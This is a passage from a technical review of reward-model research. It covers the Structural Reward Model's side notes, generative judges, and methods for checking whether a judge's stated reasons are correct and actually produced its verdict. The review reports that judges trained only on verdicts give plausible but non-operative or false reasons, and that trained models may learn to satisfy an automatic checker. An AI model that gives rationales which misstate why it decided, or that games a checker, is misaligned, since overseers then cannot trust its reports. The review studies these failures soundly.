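To train a side model, the developers start with a large collection of prompts and responses. For each prompt p and response r, they sample several candidate notes. A judge model reads the prompt, the response and a note a, and gives the note a quality score q between 0 and 1. The developers keep the note only if q reaches a threshold τ. They then fine-tune Llama-3-8B on the remaining notes with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters alone. Training minimises

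loss = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(a | p, r)

where D is the set of remaining notes. The loss falls as the side model assigns higher probability to those notes, so the side model learns to write the kind of note that the judge rates highly. Suppose the judge gives a good score to a fluent note confirming that passengers may carry 300 watt-hour power banks. The fact-checking model then trains on a false confirmation. Liu and colleagues concede that filtering with a language model can introduce noise or bias.

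This matters more if the judge is weak, and the paper is unclear about which model it used. The text describes a "high-performance LLaMa3-8B judge model", but the footnote links to OpenAI's o1, a much stronger reasoning model. An 8B judge would have roughly the same knowledge gaps as the side models it was supposed to filter for.

Once the side models are ready, each reads one response at a time. The developers append the five notes t₁ to t₅ to the prompt and response:

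x = p ⊕ r ⊕ t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄ ⊕ t₅

Here ⊕ joins texts end to end. The reward model computes the score s = RM(x) for each response in a preference pair, and training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the two scores.

The power-bank answer B might get a fact-checking note that the limit is 100 watt-hours, not 300, and four other notes that are favourable. The reward model has to learn from preference pairs that one bad note outweighs four good ones. The design has no veto or threshold to guarantee this. Unlike fixed weights, though, the reward model can in principle treat a failed fact check as decisive in an answer about airline rules and unimportant in a comic poem, and it can respond to how bad the described error is.

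The Bradley-Terry loss updates the reward model but not the side models. If a wrong note causes a wrong ranking, the reward model can learn to rely less on notes of that kind, but training won't improve the side model that wrote the note.

Liu and colleagues also concede that joining all the texts may not be the best way to combine them, because it can make the input very long. Adding a sixth dimension means collecting and filtering new notes, fine-tuning another side model and retraining the reward model on the longer input. The existing five side models can stay as they are, so the design is easier to extend than VL-MDR, but harder to extend than ArmoRM.

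### Two descriptions of the semantic model

The main text describes all five side models as fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B that write text. An appendix describes the semantic one quite differently, as a fine-tuned sentence-BERT encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector. It compares the vector of the prompt with the vector of the response:

f(p, r) = cos(E(p), E(r))

The output is a similarity score, and the paper doesn't explain how a score becomes a note. The two versions would also detect different faults. Cosine similarity can show that "portable charger" and "power bank" are close in meaning, which is useful in product search. It would barely distinguish the two power-bank answers, since both are on topic and the false limit changes only one number.

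According to the appendix, the entity model uses a product knowledge graph that updates every hour as new items go on sale. This suits a shop, but the graph would contain little about the exam questions in JudgeBench. Perhaps Liu and colleagues built one version for products and another for general text. They don't say which version produced which results, so another group would struggle to reproduce them.

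The worked example is consistent with the version that writes text. A user asks about the health effects of daily caffeine. The better response describes moderate intake and refers to recent research, while the worse one claims that coffee causes heart disease and bone loss and cites a study from 1995. The reward model scored the worse response higher without notes, at 0.68 to 0.52, but scored the better one higher with them, at 0.91 to 0.32. According to the fact-checking note on the worse response, the journal retracted the study in 2005.

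This is how the design should work, but the other notes are less impressive. The two responses have identical style notes and identical quality notes, so these give no reason to prefer either one. The entity note lists a benefit of coffee for the response in favour of it and a harm for the response against it. The side model seems to have matched its notes to each response's position instead of supplying independent background. The cited *Journal of Old Medicine* also appears to be invented, in which case the retraction can't have come from a real source.

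### Results on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the design with three backbones on parts of three benchmarks. They used the 129 chat prompts from RM-Bench, in the normal and hard settings. The RM-Bench team made the wrong answers for these by having GPT-4o insert factual errors, which human annotators then verified. Liu and colleagues also used *JudgeBench*'s 154 knowledge pairs, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built from college-level exam questions.

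The third benchmark, IFBench, comes from Peng and colleagues. Each of its 444 prompts contains several constraints, for example on length, keywords or tone, and is paired with two responses. One response meets all the constraints, and the other breaks three or more (simple), two (normal) or one (hard). On all three benchmarks, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Test | InternLM2-7B | with notes | InternLM2-20B | with notes | Llama-3-8B | with notes |
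|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, normal | 72.6 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 9.3 | 75.4 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 19.9 | 46.8 | 26.1 | 47.4 | 20.2 | 39.5 |
| JudgeBench | 56.2 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 2.6 | 59.4 |
| IFBench, simple | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 12.8 | 77.1 |
| IFBench, normal | 61.7 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 68.7 | 12.8 | 63.6 |
| IFBench, hard | 55.7 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 64.6 | 13.6 | 56.1 |
| Overall, as reported | 52.0 | 63.1 | 56.4 | 64.3 | 11.3 | 60.8 |

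The two InternLM2 models were already scalar reward models, so their rows are the most informative. Their largest gains by far, 26.9 points for the 7B model and 21.3 for the 20B model, are in RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. These gains are much too large to be noise. But even with notes, both models score below 50%, so they rate the polished wrong answer above the plain correct one slightly more than half the time.

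On JudgeBench, the 7B model gained 2.5 points, or about four of the 154 pairs, and the 20B model lost 1.9 points, or about three pairs. The sampling error is around four points, so neither change means much. The result is still disappointing, because the questions test knowledge, which the side models were supposed to add.

The simple subset of IFBench has 47 pairs, and no whole number of correct answers out of 47 gives the reported 75.1% or 77.1%. These figures may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention multiple runs.

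### Where the baseline figures come from

Every baseline figure in Liu and colleagues' table exactly matches one in the table that Peng and colleagues published in February 2025. Scalar reward models could give identical results in two separate runs with the same code, but GPT-4o is much less likely to, so Liu and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures. Reusing figures is acceptable in itself, but it causes two problems here.

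The overall scores with and without notes are not comparable. Peng and colleagues' overall scores match the average of four figures: RM-Bench normal, RM-Bench hard, JudgeBench, and IFBench pooled over all 444 pairs. The scores with notes match an average taken first within each benchmark and then across the three. The second method gives less weight to RM-Bench's hard setting, where every model does badly, and more to IFBench's small simple subset, where most do well.

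The reported gains are 11.1 points for the 7B model and 7.9 for the 20B model. Using the four-figure average on both sides reduces them to 10.2 and 7.0, and using the three-benchmark average reduces them to about 7.6 and 4.6, so the notes still help either way. In the published table, Llama-3-8B with notes (60.8) beats Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (59.2), the best scalar model among the baselines. But when both scores use the same formula, the Skywork model scores higher, by 59.2 to 58.7 or 61.8 to 60.8 depending on the formula.

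The other problem is that the reused table leaves out Peng and colleagues' results for three reasoning models used as judges and for their own RewardAgent. On the four-figure average, DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.1, o3-mini 62.8, and an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate it) 50.3. RewardAgent scored 72.5 with GPT-4o mini as its main model and 63.2 with Llama-3-8B. Averaged the same way, the best Structural Reward Model scores 63.3 and the Llama version 58.7.

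Liu and colleagues kept only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B as generative competitors, all general-purpose models prompted to judge. They therefore don't support their claim that the design outperforms generative reward models where strong reasoning models are concerned, and they don't compare it with any generative model trained specifically to judge. DeepSeek-R1 is admittedly far larger than a 20B model, and RewardAgent has the advantage of seeing both responses, so it can limit its checks to the facts on which they differ.

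### Why Llama-3-8B scored 11.3

The paper's most striking result is Llama-3-8B's rise from 11.3 to 60.8. A score of 11.3 can't measure how well the model tells good responses from bad ones. On JudgeBench it got only four of 154 pairs right, or 2.6%. If it had actually chosen the wrong response in the other 150, reversing every verdict would give 97.4%, far better than any other model in the table.

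The score must therefore include many cases in which the model didn't make a usable choice. This can happen in the protocol of Tan and colleagues, where a judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdict changes, so a judge that always picked the first response would score zero. Ties in both orders also count as wrong. Answers in the wrong format could also lower the score. Peng and colleagues ran their baselines with code from the RewardBench team and don't explain the low figures, so the exact cause is unknown.

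Whatever the cause, the comparison is between a chat model that failed at the task format and a trained reward model that also has notes. Training Llama-3-8B as an ordinary scalar reward model would have removed most of the difference. On the four-figure average, two other scalar models of about the same size, ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, score 56.5 and 58.1, compared with 58.7 for Llama-3-8B with notes. The models used different training data, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests a gain of one or two points instead of fifty.

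The InternLM2 comparison lacks the same control. The baselines are the released reward models, while the versions with notes had further training on data the paper doesn't name for these runs. Some of the improvement may come from the additional preference pairs. To isolate the effect of the notes, Liu and colleagues would have had to train each backbone on the same pairs without notes.

### What happens without the fact-checking notes

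In the ablation, Liu and colleagues removed one side model at a time. Removing the fact-checking model lowered accuracy by 13.2 points on RM-Bench, 14.6 on JudgeBench and 12.3 on IFBench. Removing the semantic model lowered it by 9.6, 7.5 and 7.8 points, and removing any of the other three lowered it by 1.3 to 5.1. They take this as confirmation that the fact-checking and semantic models contribute most to accuracy.

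These numbers are hard to reconcile with the main results. Adding all five notes raised JudgeBench accuracy by only 2.5 points for the 7B model and lowered it by 1.9 points for the 20B model, yet removing just the fact-checking note lowered it by 14.6 points in the ablation. Accuracy without that note would be about 44 or 45% whichever of the three backbones the ablation used, which is worse than guessing and more than ten points below either InternLM2 model without any notes.

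A likely explanation is that the reward model had learned to expect five notes and then received four, so it would do badly even if the missing note added little information. Retraining it with four notes would show how much the fifth contributes, but Liu and colleagues don't report whether they did this. If they did, the remaining four notes must be misleading on knowledge questions, which would be a more serious problem for the design.

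The drop on IFBench supports the same conclusion. A fact check shouldn't matter much for judging whether a response has the right length or contains a required keyword. Peng and colleagues ran a similar ablation on RewardAgent, replacing its factuality check with a single score from a language model. With GPT-4o mini, accuracy fell by 19.1 points on RM-Bench and 15.3 on JudgeBench, but by only 1.9 on IFBench. Replacing the instruction check instead lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on IFBench and changed it little elsewhere. One would expect these results if each check measures what it was designed to measure. The Structural Reward Model's losses, by contrast, are almost the same on all three benchmarks.

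### The industrial test

The best evidence for the design comes from a larger experiment with private data. Liu and colleagues collected 1.8 million samples, which professional annotators labelled with preferences and reviewed, and about 150,000 more for testing. They trained InternLM2-20B with either a plain reward model or the Structural Reward Model, using three methods: PPO; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs; and GRPO, which compares several of the model's responses to the same prompt.

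| Measure | DPO, plain | DPO, with notes | PPO, plain | PPO, with notes | GRPO, plain | GRPO, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.1 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Factual knowledge | 78.8 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 80.6 | 82.4 |
| Hallucination (lower is better) | 14.5 | 8.6 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| Creativity | 75.2 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 81.7 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Complex reasoning | 61.2 | 67.5 | 62.7 | 68.9 | 62.9 | 68.4 |

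The notes improved every measure under every method, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40% each time. With this many test samples, sampling error is negligible. Differences between training runs could still explain some of the smaller gains, but they are very unlikely to explain such a large and consistent drop in hallucination. The comparison is also fairer than the public one, because both reward models were used to train the same base model.

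The paper doesn't explain how the team counted hallucinations. If the team used an automatic checker similar to the fact-checking model, the language model may have partly learned to satisfy that kind of checker. The test's only comparison is with a plain reward model, so it doesn't show whether a generative reward model would have done as well or better.

The data also don't match the argument for the design, which depends on products with a single domain and a known set of qualities, and on engineers using the notes to find faults. The data cover mathematics, code, factual questions, creative writing, several languages and professional tasks, which is the usual range of a general assistant, but not search or recommendation. A reward model with notes does seem to be a better training signal for a general assistant, but the experiment didn't test either of the conditions the argument depends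 on.

Peng and colleagues' training experiment makes the effect on factual accuracy more believable, since it comes from another group and uses public tests. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of eight responses that Zephyr-7B wrote to each prompt, then trained Zephyr-7B on these pairs with DPO. When ArmoRM chose the pairs, accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA fell from 54.8% to 51.6%. With RewardAgent, which adds factuality and instruction checks to ArmoRM's score, accuracy rose slightly to 55.3%. RewardAgent adds up scores, while the Structural Reward Model takes notes from its side models as input, so a separate fact check may matter more than the form in which the reward model receives it.

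## Generative reward models and whether their reasons explain their verdicts

A generative reward model outputs a rationale with its verdict, whereas the Structural Reward Model uses its notes only as input. A developer can therefore read that answer B lost because it gave a false limit for power banks. But the rationale explains the verdict only if the stated reason is true and influenced the choice.

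### From a judging prompt to a verdict

A generative reward model reads a prompt containing the user's question, one or more responses, and instructions on what to assess. It writes a rationale token by token, then ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can extract, such as "A". An ordinary chat model can do this without further training, and researchers then usually call it an LLM-as-a-judge.

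The verdict can also be a probability. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as next-token prediction. The model answers a question such as "Is this answer correct?", and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "Yes". This gives a graded score without adding a new output head to the model. If the model reasons in writing first, the probability also depends on what it wrote.

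Rationales vary from sample to sample, and verdicts can vary with them. If x stands for the prompt and responses, r for a rationale and v for a verdict, the overall probability of a verdict is

P(v | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(v | x, r)

There are too many possible rationales to sum over, so developers sample a few and average the verdict probabilities or take a majority vote. If a single sample gives the right verdict with probability 0.7, a majority of five samples is right with probability 0.84. But if a single sample is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.32. Voting reduces random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. It also makes the verdict harder to interpret, because three votes for answer A can come with three different reasons, and each vote requires generating another full rationale.

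Training a language model with a pairwise judge requires a second response to compare with the model's own. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had another model write a reference response to each prompt in advance. The model being trained, Qwen3-8B, got a reward of +1 when the judge preferred its response to the reference and −1 otherwise. It therefore learned only from the judge's verdict, however detailed the rationale was.

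### Where the criteria come from

A generative reward model with no fixed criteria may cover many criteria briefly without examining the most important ones in depth. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in how an earlier generative reward model distributed its tokens on two parts of RM-Bench.

One answer is to have the model write its own criteria. DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), does this for each prompt and can vote over several samples. Jiao and colleagues describe it as writing the criteria freely in a single turn, alongside a fixed general rubric. For the power-bank question, it might write "states the correct watt-hour limit for cabin luggage", which is more specific than "factuality". But the criteria change with every prompt, so a developer can't easily count how many responses failed on factuality last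 week.

BR-RM, the design in *Think Twice*, keeps a fixed list of nine dimensions but uses only a few each time. In its first turn, the model reads the prompt and both responses, selects the dimensions, and writes a short analysis of each response that points out possible problems. In its second turn, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. The instructions for the second turn set priorities by type of task, for example correctness before clarity when accuracy matters most.

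This is similar to VL-MDR's gate, which selects three of 21 dimensions, but that gate's only input is the question. BR-RM selects dimensions after reading the responses, so it can select safety because a response contains something dangerous, even if the question gave no hint of it. It gives the reader a list of the dimensions it examined and a discussion in prose, but no scores for those dimensions.

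RationalRewards (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a reward model for image generation and editing. It writes a critique and a score from 1 to 4 on each of four fixed dimensions: faithfulness to the text, faithfulness to the source image, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of any text in the picture. This makes it a structured reward model as well as a generative one.

Its training data had preference labels but no written reasons, so a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote a rationale for each pair after seeing the human preference. The same model then tried to predict the preference from the pair and the rationale, without the label, and succeeded for about 72% of the rationales. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to write such rationales without seeing the label.

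The check shows that a rationale points to the preferred image, but a rationale that invents a flaw in the other image would also pass if the larger model didn't detect the invention. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, avoid writing rationales with the label in view for a similar reason. A network that is given the label may learn to justify any label.

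RationalRewards also outperformed a model trained on the larger model's judgments without this procedure, scoring 80.1% to 62.8% on pairs of edited images. But the procedure also brought in the human labels, which could explain the gain by themselves.

Its critiques also helped image generators improve their edits. This is better evidence that the critiques contain real information, because critiques that named imaginary faults would be unlikely to help as much as these did. When any dimension scored below 3, the researchers had the generator try again with a request revised using the critique. On a benchmark of physically realistic editing, this raised the score of one generator, Flux.1 Kontext, from 41.1 to 48.1, while rewriting the request without looking at the first image raised it only to 45.3. A second generator's score rose from 49.7 to 55.7 with the critique and to 51.0 when the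 request was rewritten without looking at the first image.

### A scalar head that reads a generated assessment

Lee and colleagues published LatentRM in July 2026. It combines a generated rationale with a scalar verdict. A generator reads the prompt and all the responses, writes its own rubric, assesses each response against it and ends with a score from 0 to 10 for each. A second network then reads the prompt, the responses and this whole assessment. It takes the internal vector h_i at the token just before the i-th written score and computes

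s_i = w · h_i

The s_i are the rewards. The written scores are a by-product.

The two networks train together. The second network learns from human rankings, with a loss that reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two responses. The generator's reward is the log probability that the second network assigns to the correct ranking, so the generator learns to write whatever helps the second network's scalar head rank correctly.

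The Structural Reward Model's side models get no such feedback. LatentRM uses a different rubric for each prompt, so it has no fixed dimensions and isn't a structured reward model in the sense used here.

On held-out data from its training sources, LatentRM's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.712 with the true rankings, compared with 0.588 for a purely generative model on the same backbone. The gap was smaller on RM-Bench, which was new to all the models, where LatentRM scored 82.8% and the generative model 81.3%. These results come from a single training run per model.

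The scalar head often ranked the responses correctly even when the written scores put them in the wrong order. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that the head uses the reasoning as evidence and doesn't just copy the written scores. This helps accuracy but makes the assessment less reliable as an explanation of the reward. For example, the written scores might be 8 out of 10 for the false power-bank answer and 6 for the true one, while the reward is higher for the true one. The second network also receives the responses directly, so its output could depend on something that isn't in the assessment.

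### What training on verdicts leaves open

Most generative reward models are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the verdict is correct. In BR-RM, a typical case, a trace (the text of both turns) gets 0 if the verdict matches the human label, −10 if it doesn't, and −100 if the format is wrong. GRPO, the training method, samples several traces for the same pair, subtracts the mean reward from each trace's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. If six of eight well-formed traces are right and two are wrong, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

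Every token in a trace gets the same value. A trace that prefers the true power-bank answer because of its "confident tone" gets +0.58 for that phrase, the same as a trace that identifies the false limit. The dimensions BR-RM chooses in its first turn aren't checked separately either, and the choice counts as good if the verdict is right.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Judging the Justification*. The expected reward depends only on P(v* | x), the overall probability of the correct verdict v*. The individual terms in the sum over rationales given earlier can change a great deal while the total stays the same. Two judges that are right 75% of the time therefore get the same expected reward, even if one gives sound reasons and the other gives empty ones.

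### Plausible, correct and operative reasons

The reason a model gives for its verdict can be plausible, correct or operative, and these properties are easy to confuse. A reason is plausible if a reader would accept it as a justification without checking it. It is correct if it is true of the responses and favours the one that won. It is operative if it led the model to its verdict.

For the power-bank pair, "A is more direct and easier to follow" is a plausible reason to prefer A, but it is incorrect because B is better organised. "B gives the limit as 300 watt-hours, but it is 100" is correct. But suppose the model picked A because it tends to pick whichever response comes first, and then wrote the sentence about the limit. That reason would be plausible and correct but not operative. If B had come first, the same model might have chosen B and given its layout as the reason.

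A developer can repair a bad answer with any correct reason, and it hardly matters how the reward model arrived at it. But to predict how the reward model will judge new responses, or what a language model will learn by training against it, the developer needs to know the reason that actually produced the verdict.

An example from Sun and colleagues shows how a right verdict can come with a false reason. The question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly answered 6.62 hours, while response B made a unit conversion error and answered about five minutes. Two rationales sampled from Qwen3-8B both favoured A. One identified the error, but the other described B's five minutes as "factually correct" and favoured A mainly for its presentation.

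### How often judges find the experts' reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of human experts' reasons a judge also finds. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compare two responses and explain their preference in writing. They sampled 250 pairs from each of four areas, had GPT-5 split the experts' explanations into separate points, leaving out vague ones, and kept the pairs with three to seven points. (This group, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, is separate from the groups behind ArmoRM and RationalRewards, whose first authors are also named Wang.)

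Each judge listed its five most important reasons before giving a verdict. Another language model compared these with the experts' points and gave each match a score from 0 to 1. A judge's reason could count towards only one expert point, so a single broad statement couldn't match several. Rationale consistency is then

RC = average over pairs of (total score of the best matching ÷ number of expert points)

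If the experts made three points about the power-bank answers and the judge matched one fully and one halfway, the pair would count as 0.5.

The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called "Tips" with a "count limit 100". Both models preferred response B. The experts noted, among other things, that A never used the name and that its advertisements exceeded 100 characters. o3's reasons matched three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini's, which included B's emoji and clear labels, matched none.

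The same example shows why agreeing with experts isn't quite the same as being correct. The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words. Response A has roughly 65 words, so it would comply with a limit of 100 words, and the paper's discussion refers to a "word-count constraint". A judge that took the limit to be in words would lose credit for a defensible reading. It is also hard to say how low 0.4 is without knowing how much of one expert's list a second expert would find.

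The metric seems fairly stable. Scores from two matching models agreed closely, and the ranking of judges was similar on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs labelled by different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In their experiments, the models learned a shortcut that the training reward didn't penalise. In AI safety, "deceptive alignment" usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue different goals later, and nothing in the experiments suggests that the judges had such goals.

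### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The proposed remedy is to multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for the reasons. The second factor is average precision:

AP = (1/n) Σ_k P@k · m_k

Here n is the number of expert points, m_k is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 if not, and P@k is the share of the first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts made two points. AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, if the judge's first and third reasons match, and (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58, if the second and third match. This rewards a judge for putting the important reasons first. The whole reward is zero if the verdict is wrong.

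The formula doesn't penalize reasons listed after the last match. The list had no fixed length during training, so a judge could raise its expected reward by adding more guesses at the end. The tests allowed only five reasons, which limits how much this could have inflated the results.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, whereas with the combined reward it was 0.05%. The reward for verdicts changed in nearly the same way in both training runs, so the usual training curve doesn't show the decline.

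Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train a language model. On Arena Hard v2, a chat benchmark, the model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% in creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the other model. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Spurious correctness and its link to training results

Lai and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, ask a simpler question about each right verdict: does the rationale contain the decisive reason? Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts for which it doesn't:

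S-Corr = (right verdicts with the wrong reason) ÷ (all right verdicts)

They also report a fidelity score, the share of all pairs with both the right verdict and the right reason.

RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general model, differed by less than one point in accuracy on each of three benchmarks. When they served as judges in training, the reward rose steadily with both. But on other tests, the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with the wrong reason, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

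The proposed training method, R-Align, gives a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model finds that its rationale contains the decisive reason from a reference rationale. The table shows, in percent, how the reasons changed under R-Align and under Wang and colleagues' method.

| Measure | Test pairs | Before training | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
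|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency (higher is better) | HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Rationale consistency | Creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-8B (lower is better) | HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 |

Training on verdicts made the reasons worse in four of the five rows. Rewarding the reasons helped in all five, but by only 1.4 points for creative writing, which had different annotators from the training data. Part of the large gain on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

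The references in R-Align are a weak point. For HelpSteer3, Gemini-3-Pro merged the comments of three human annotators. The other two benchmarks had no comments, so Gemini-3-Pro was given the correct label and wrote a justification for it, much like the larger model in RationalRewards. Gemini-3-Pro also graded the judges against these references. Unsurprisingly, as a judge it had the lowest spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and below 2% on the others.

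Lai and colleagues compared its grading with human grading on 53 cases and found an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of sound rationales that a grader approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. The score is less impressive than it looks, because a grader that approved every rationale would get 0.75 if 60% of them were sound.

Lai and colleagues concede that several reasons can be valid for the same pair, but argue that this matters little in practice because other strong models also do well. For example, GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 11.7% on HelpSteer3. This is evidence against the explanation that Gemini only prefers its own wording, but it could also mean that strong language models tend to mention the same things, whether or not people would.

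Lai and colleagues' most important claim is that fidelity, unlike accuracy, predicts training results. They report correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 between the fidelity score and the trained language model's average result, against 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. This rests on very few judges. The paper lists full training results for six of them, and across those six the correlations work out to 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still does better, but by a much smaller margin. Most of the reported difference probably comes from RRM-32B, which had average accuracy, very poor reasons and a failed training run.

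One such case deserves attention, but it can't establish a general rule. The six judges also aren't independent evidence, because three are versions of the same 14B model and two of the others share Lai and colleagues' training recipe.

Language models scored higher on average when trained with R-Align judges than with judges trained on verdicts alone. Qwen3-8B started with an average of 53.9 over eight benchmarks. Training it with an 8B judge raised the average to 57.6 when the judge was trained on verdicts alone and to 59.7 when the judge was trained with R-Align. With 14B judges, the averages were 59.4 and 61.7. The 8B judge without any extra training produced an average of 58.1, so training it on verdicts made it slightly less useful as a judge. The gains were mostly on general chat benchmarks. On a test of precise instruction following, the score of the model trained with the 8B R-Align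 judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

### Checking a rationale without a reference

Sun and colleagues' method, DECERT, published in October 2026, avoids reference rationales altogether. Its judge writes one block per criterion, with an observation about each response, a winner and an explanation. Other language models then score three properties of the rationale:

- **Soundness** is high if the observations are true of the responses and the conclusions follow from them. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.
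- **Coverage** is the weighted share of important issues that the rationale addresses. A separate model lists these issues beforehand, without seeing the rationale.
- **Decision support** measures whether the stated comparisons add up to the verdict, given a fixed weight for each criterion.

The total is the geometric mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. In the example about light, the two rationales got 0.98 and 0.49.

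Decision support counts anything the rationale doesn't settle as evidence against the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for the power-bank pair shows only that B's limit is false. Correctness then adds 0.30 in favour of A, and the other three criteria subtract 0.70 because they count as if B had won them. The sum is −0.40, which becomes 0.30 when rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. If a fuller rationale also shows that A and B tie on instructions and completeness and that B is clearer, the sum is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, or about 0.58 after rescaling.

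So a rationale that contains only the decisive reason scores poorly, even though a reader might find it the better explanation. If the fuller rationale had also listed B's greater completeness, the sum would be −0.10, and the correct verdict would count as unsupported. Fixed weights are again the problem, because they let several small advantages outweigh a false fact.

To build training data, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of responses, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They always ranked judgments with the right verdict above those with the wrong one. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best and worst rationales for training if their scores differed by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from such cases. Adding these pairs to training on verdicts raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons that a Llama-3.1-8B judge got right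 in both response orders from 46.7% to 52.9%.

DECERT also improved the reasons on a measure it wasn't trained on. Average precision on the HelpSteer3 points from Wang and colleagues rose from 0.206 before training to 0.262 after. Training without the pairs that differ in their rationales raised it only to 0.221.

When the researchers deliberately damaged rationales, the combined score fell noticeably for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also fell for about one in five rationales to which the researchers had only added true but irrelevant details.

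Coverage is the least reliable part. GPT-4o-mini, which lists the important issues, found only 29% of the issues that humans had annotated in 500 examples, and only 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. GPT-4o found only slightly more. A rationale can therefore get a full coverage score and still miss most of what a person would consider important.

All three methods try to measure whether a model's reasons are correct. Wang and colleagues measure agreement with human experts, Lai and colleagues measure agreement with a reference that is often model-written, and Sun and colleagues check the claims and the logic directly. Decision support comes closest to testing whether the reasons explain the verdict, but it only tests whether the verdict follows from the written rationale. A rationale written after the model has reached its verdict can easily pass that test. Sun and colleagues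 say their results don't show that rationales reflect the model's actual decision process.

### Testing whether a reason produced the verdict

Some of the results bear on whether a judge's stated reasons determine its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons and not the verdict, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A model can therefore write reasons that match the experts' and still choose the response those reasons don't support. Rewarding both removes the contradiction, but it could do so by training two separate skills that happen to agree.

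Swapping the order of the responses gives more direct evidence. Sun and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3 pairs in both orders, with deterministic sampling. Before training, the model preferred the same response in both orders for only 61.2% of pairs. For the other 38.8%, the verdict changed when only the order did, so a rationale about content alone can't fully explain it. After training with DECERT, the verdict still changed for about a quarter of the pairs.

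Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. For example, one could correct the false limit in answer B and check whether the rationale still lists it as an error. After training, the share of cases in which the rationale repeated an outdated claim fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen3-8B. This shows that the rationales depend more on what the responses contain, but not that the verdicts depend on the rationales.

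To test that, a researcher would keep the responses fixed and replace the rationale's sentence about the false limit with a neutral one. If P(A | x, r), the model's probability of choosing A, drops a lot, the sentence had some influence on the verdict, whereas a negligible change means it had little or none.

A large change would not rule out that the model leaned towards A before it wrote anything, and that this leaning shaped the rationale, which then shaped the verdict. Comparing the final verdict with one the model gives before any reasoning would help to detect this. The judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* already gives such an early verdict with its first token. If the early verdict nearly always matched the final one, even on pairs where the early one was wrong, the rationale would mostly be a defence of a choice the model had already made.

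## When dimension scores diagnose a bad answer

Dimension scores raise the same doubt as written reasons. In the power-bank example, answer B scored 0.2 for factuality. A developer who sees this score will probably conclude that B contains a false claim, that the claim counted against B, and that correcting it would improve the answer. The score supports these conclusions only if it meets four conditions.

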